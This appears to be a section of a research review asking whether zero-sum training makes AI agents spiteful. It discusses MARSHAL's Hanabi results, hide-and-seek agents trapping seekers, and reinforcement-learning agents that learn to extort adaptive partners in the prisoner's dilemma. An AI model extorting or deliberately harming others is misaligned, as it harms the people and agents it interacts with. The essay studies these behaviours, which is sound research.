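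The researchers would also have to reward agents for their points rather than their rank. If only the winner gets a prize, an agent with 10 points can gain by giving up 1 point to make a rival with 12 lose 5, and winning 9 to 7. This sacrifice doesn't show hostility, because the agent makes it to win the prize. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* addresses this problem in tournaments.

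Hide-and-seek agents do not observe the reward rules, so if researchers changed the rules and kept the policy fixed, the hiders would probably continue to trap seekers. The researchers would have to let the agents keep learning and measure how quickly the trapping disappeared. They would also need to compare trapping with a harmless habit that had earned as much reward for as long, such as moving boxes to a marked place. If trapping lasted much longer, that would be some evidence that the agents had learned more than a routine.

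### The closest experiments

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained agents in zero-sum competition and then measured whether they would give up some of their own reward to harm a rival. Some studies have tested competitively trained agents in games where both players can gain, but they did not measure this.

In the nearest study, *MARSHAL* (2025), Yuan, Xu and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen3-4B through self-play. Some versions trained only on tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker, a simple three-card form of poker. The researchers then tested them on two versions of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players share one score and see each other's cards but not their own. They also tested SPIRAL, an earlier model trained only on zero-sum games.

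| Training | Mini Hanabi (out of 4) | Simple Hanabi (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No game training | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| SPIRAL | 1.49 | 0.84 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.02 | 1.79 |
| Kuhn poker and tic-tac-toe | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Mini Hanabi | 2.22 | 2.04 |

Training on either competitive game alone made the model better at cooperating, but training on both made it slightly worse than no game training. The researchers say it is natural that the model trained on both failed to learn cooperative skills, but this does not explain why the models trained on one game improved.

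A model may also score low in Hanabi for reasons unrelated to its willingness to cooperate. The model trained on tic-tac-toe lost 9.6 per cent of its Mini Hanabi games because its answers were too long. Another model, trained on Kuhn poker against an opponent that did not learn, scored zero in both versions of Hanabi, but it also lost every game of tic-tac-toe, so its problems were not limited to cooperation.

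Hanabi is a poor test for spite for the opposite reason to hide-and-seek, because both players receive the same reward. With *s* = *r*, the total becomes (1 − *b*)*r*, so the best policy is the same for every *b* below 1. An agent would play badly on purpose only if it cared more about its partner's loss than about its own gain. In these tests the partner was also a copy of the same model rather than a former rival.

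*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) provides some evidence on whether a harmful tactic persists. Its agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players can gain. Some first learned to extort a partner that adapted to them, pressing it to cooperate while they took the larger share. When the researchers paired two of these agents and let them keep learning, both moved towards cooperation, on average over ten training runs.

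The extortion faded because it no longer worked against a partner doing the same thing. Instrumental harm should fade in that case, and the result counts against the idea that a rewarded way of harming others always becomes fixed. But the agents had not trained in a zero-sum game, and they never had to choose whether to harm a partner at a loss to themselves. Agents that trained only against one other learner, rather than a varied set of opponents, ended up defecting against each other. Hide-and-seek agents also trained only against other learners, but defection can come from self-interest rather than hostility.

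Other studies test general-purpose language models, whose training included much besides competition. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. The models were about equally good at competing, but their willingness to cooperate varied 48-fold. Skill at competing therefore does not seem to determine how cooperative a model is. The best predictor of cooperation was the company that made the model, which suggests that other parts of training strongly affect it.

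Some of this work measures whether models will accept a loss to harm others. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tests models for envy, which can include accepting a loss to reduce a rival's advantage. In one game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o gave up points in 98 per cent of cases to punish players who had failed to cooperate. Such punishment can support cooperation and need not be spite. To find out whether competition makes a model spiteful, researchers would have to give the same tests to two copies of one model, only one of which had trained in zero-sum games.
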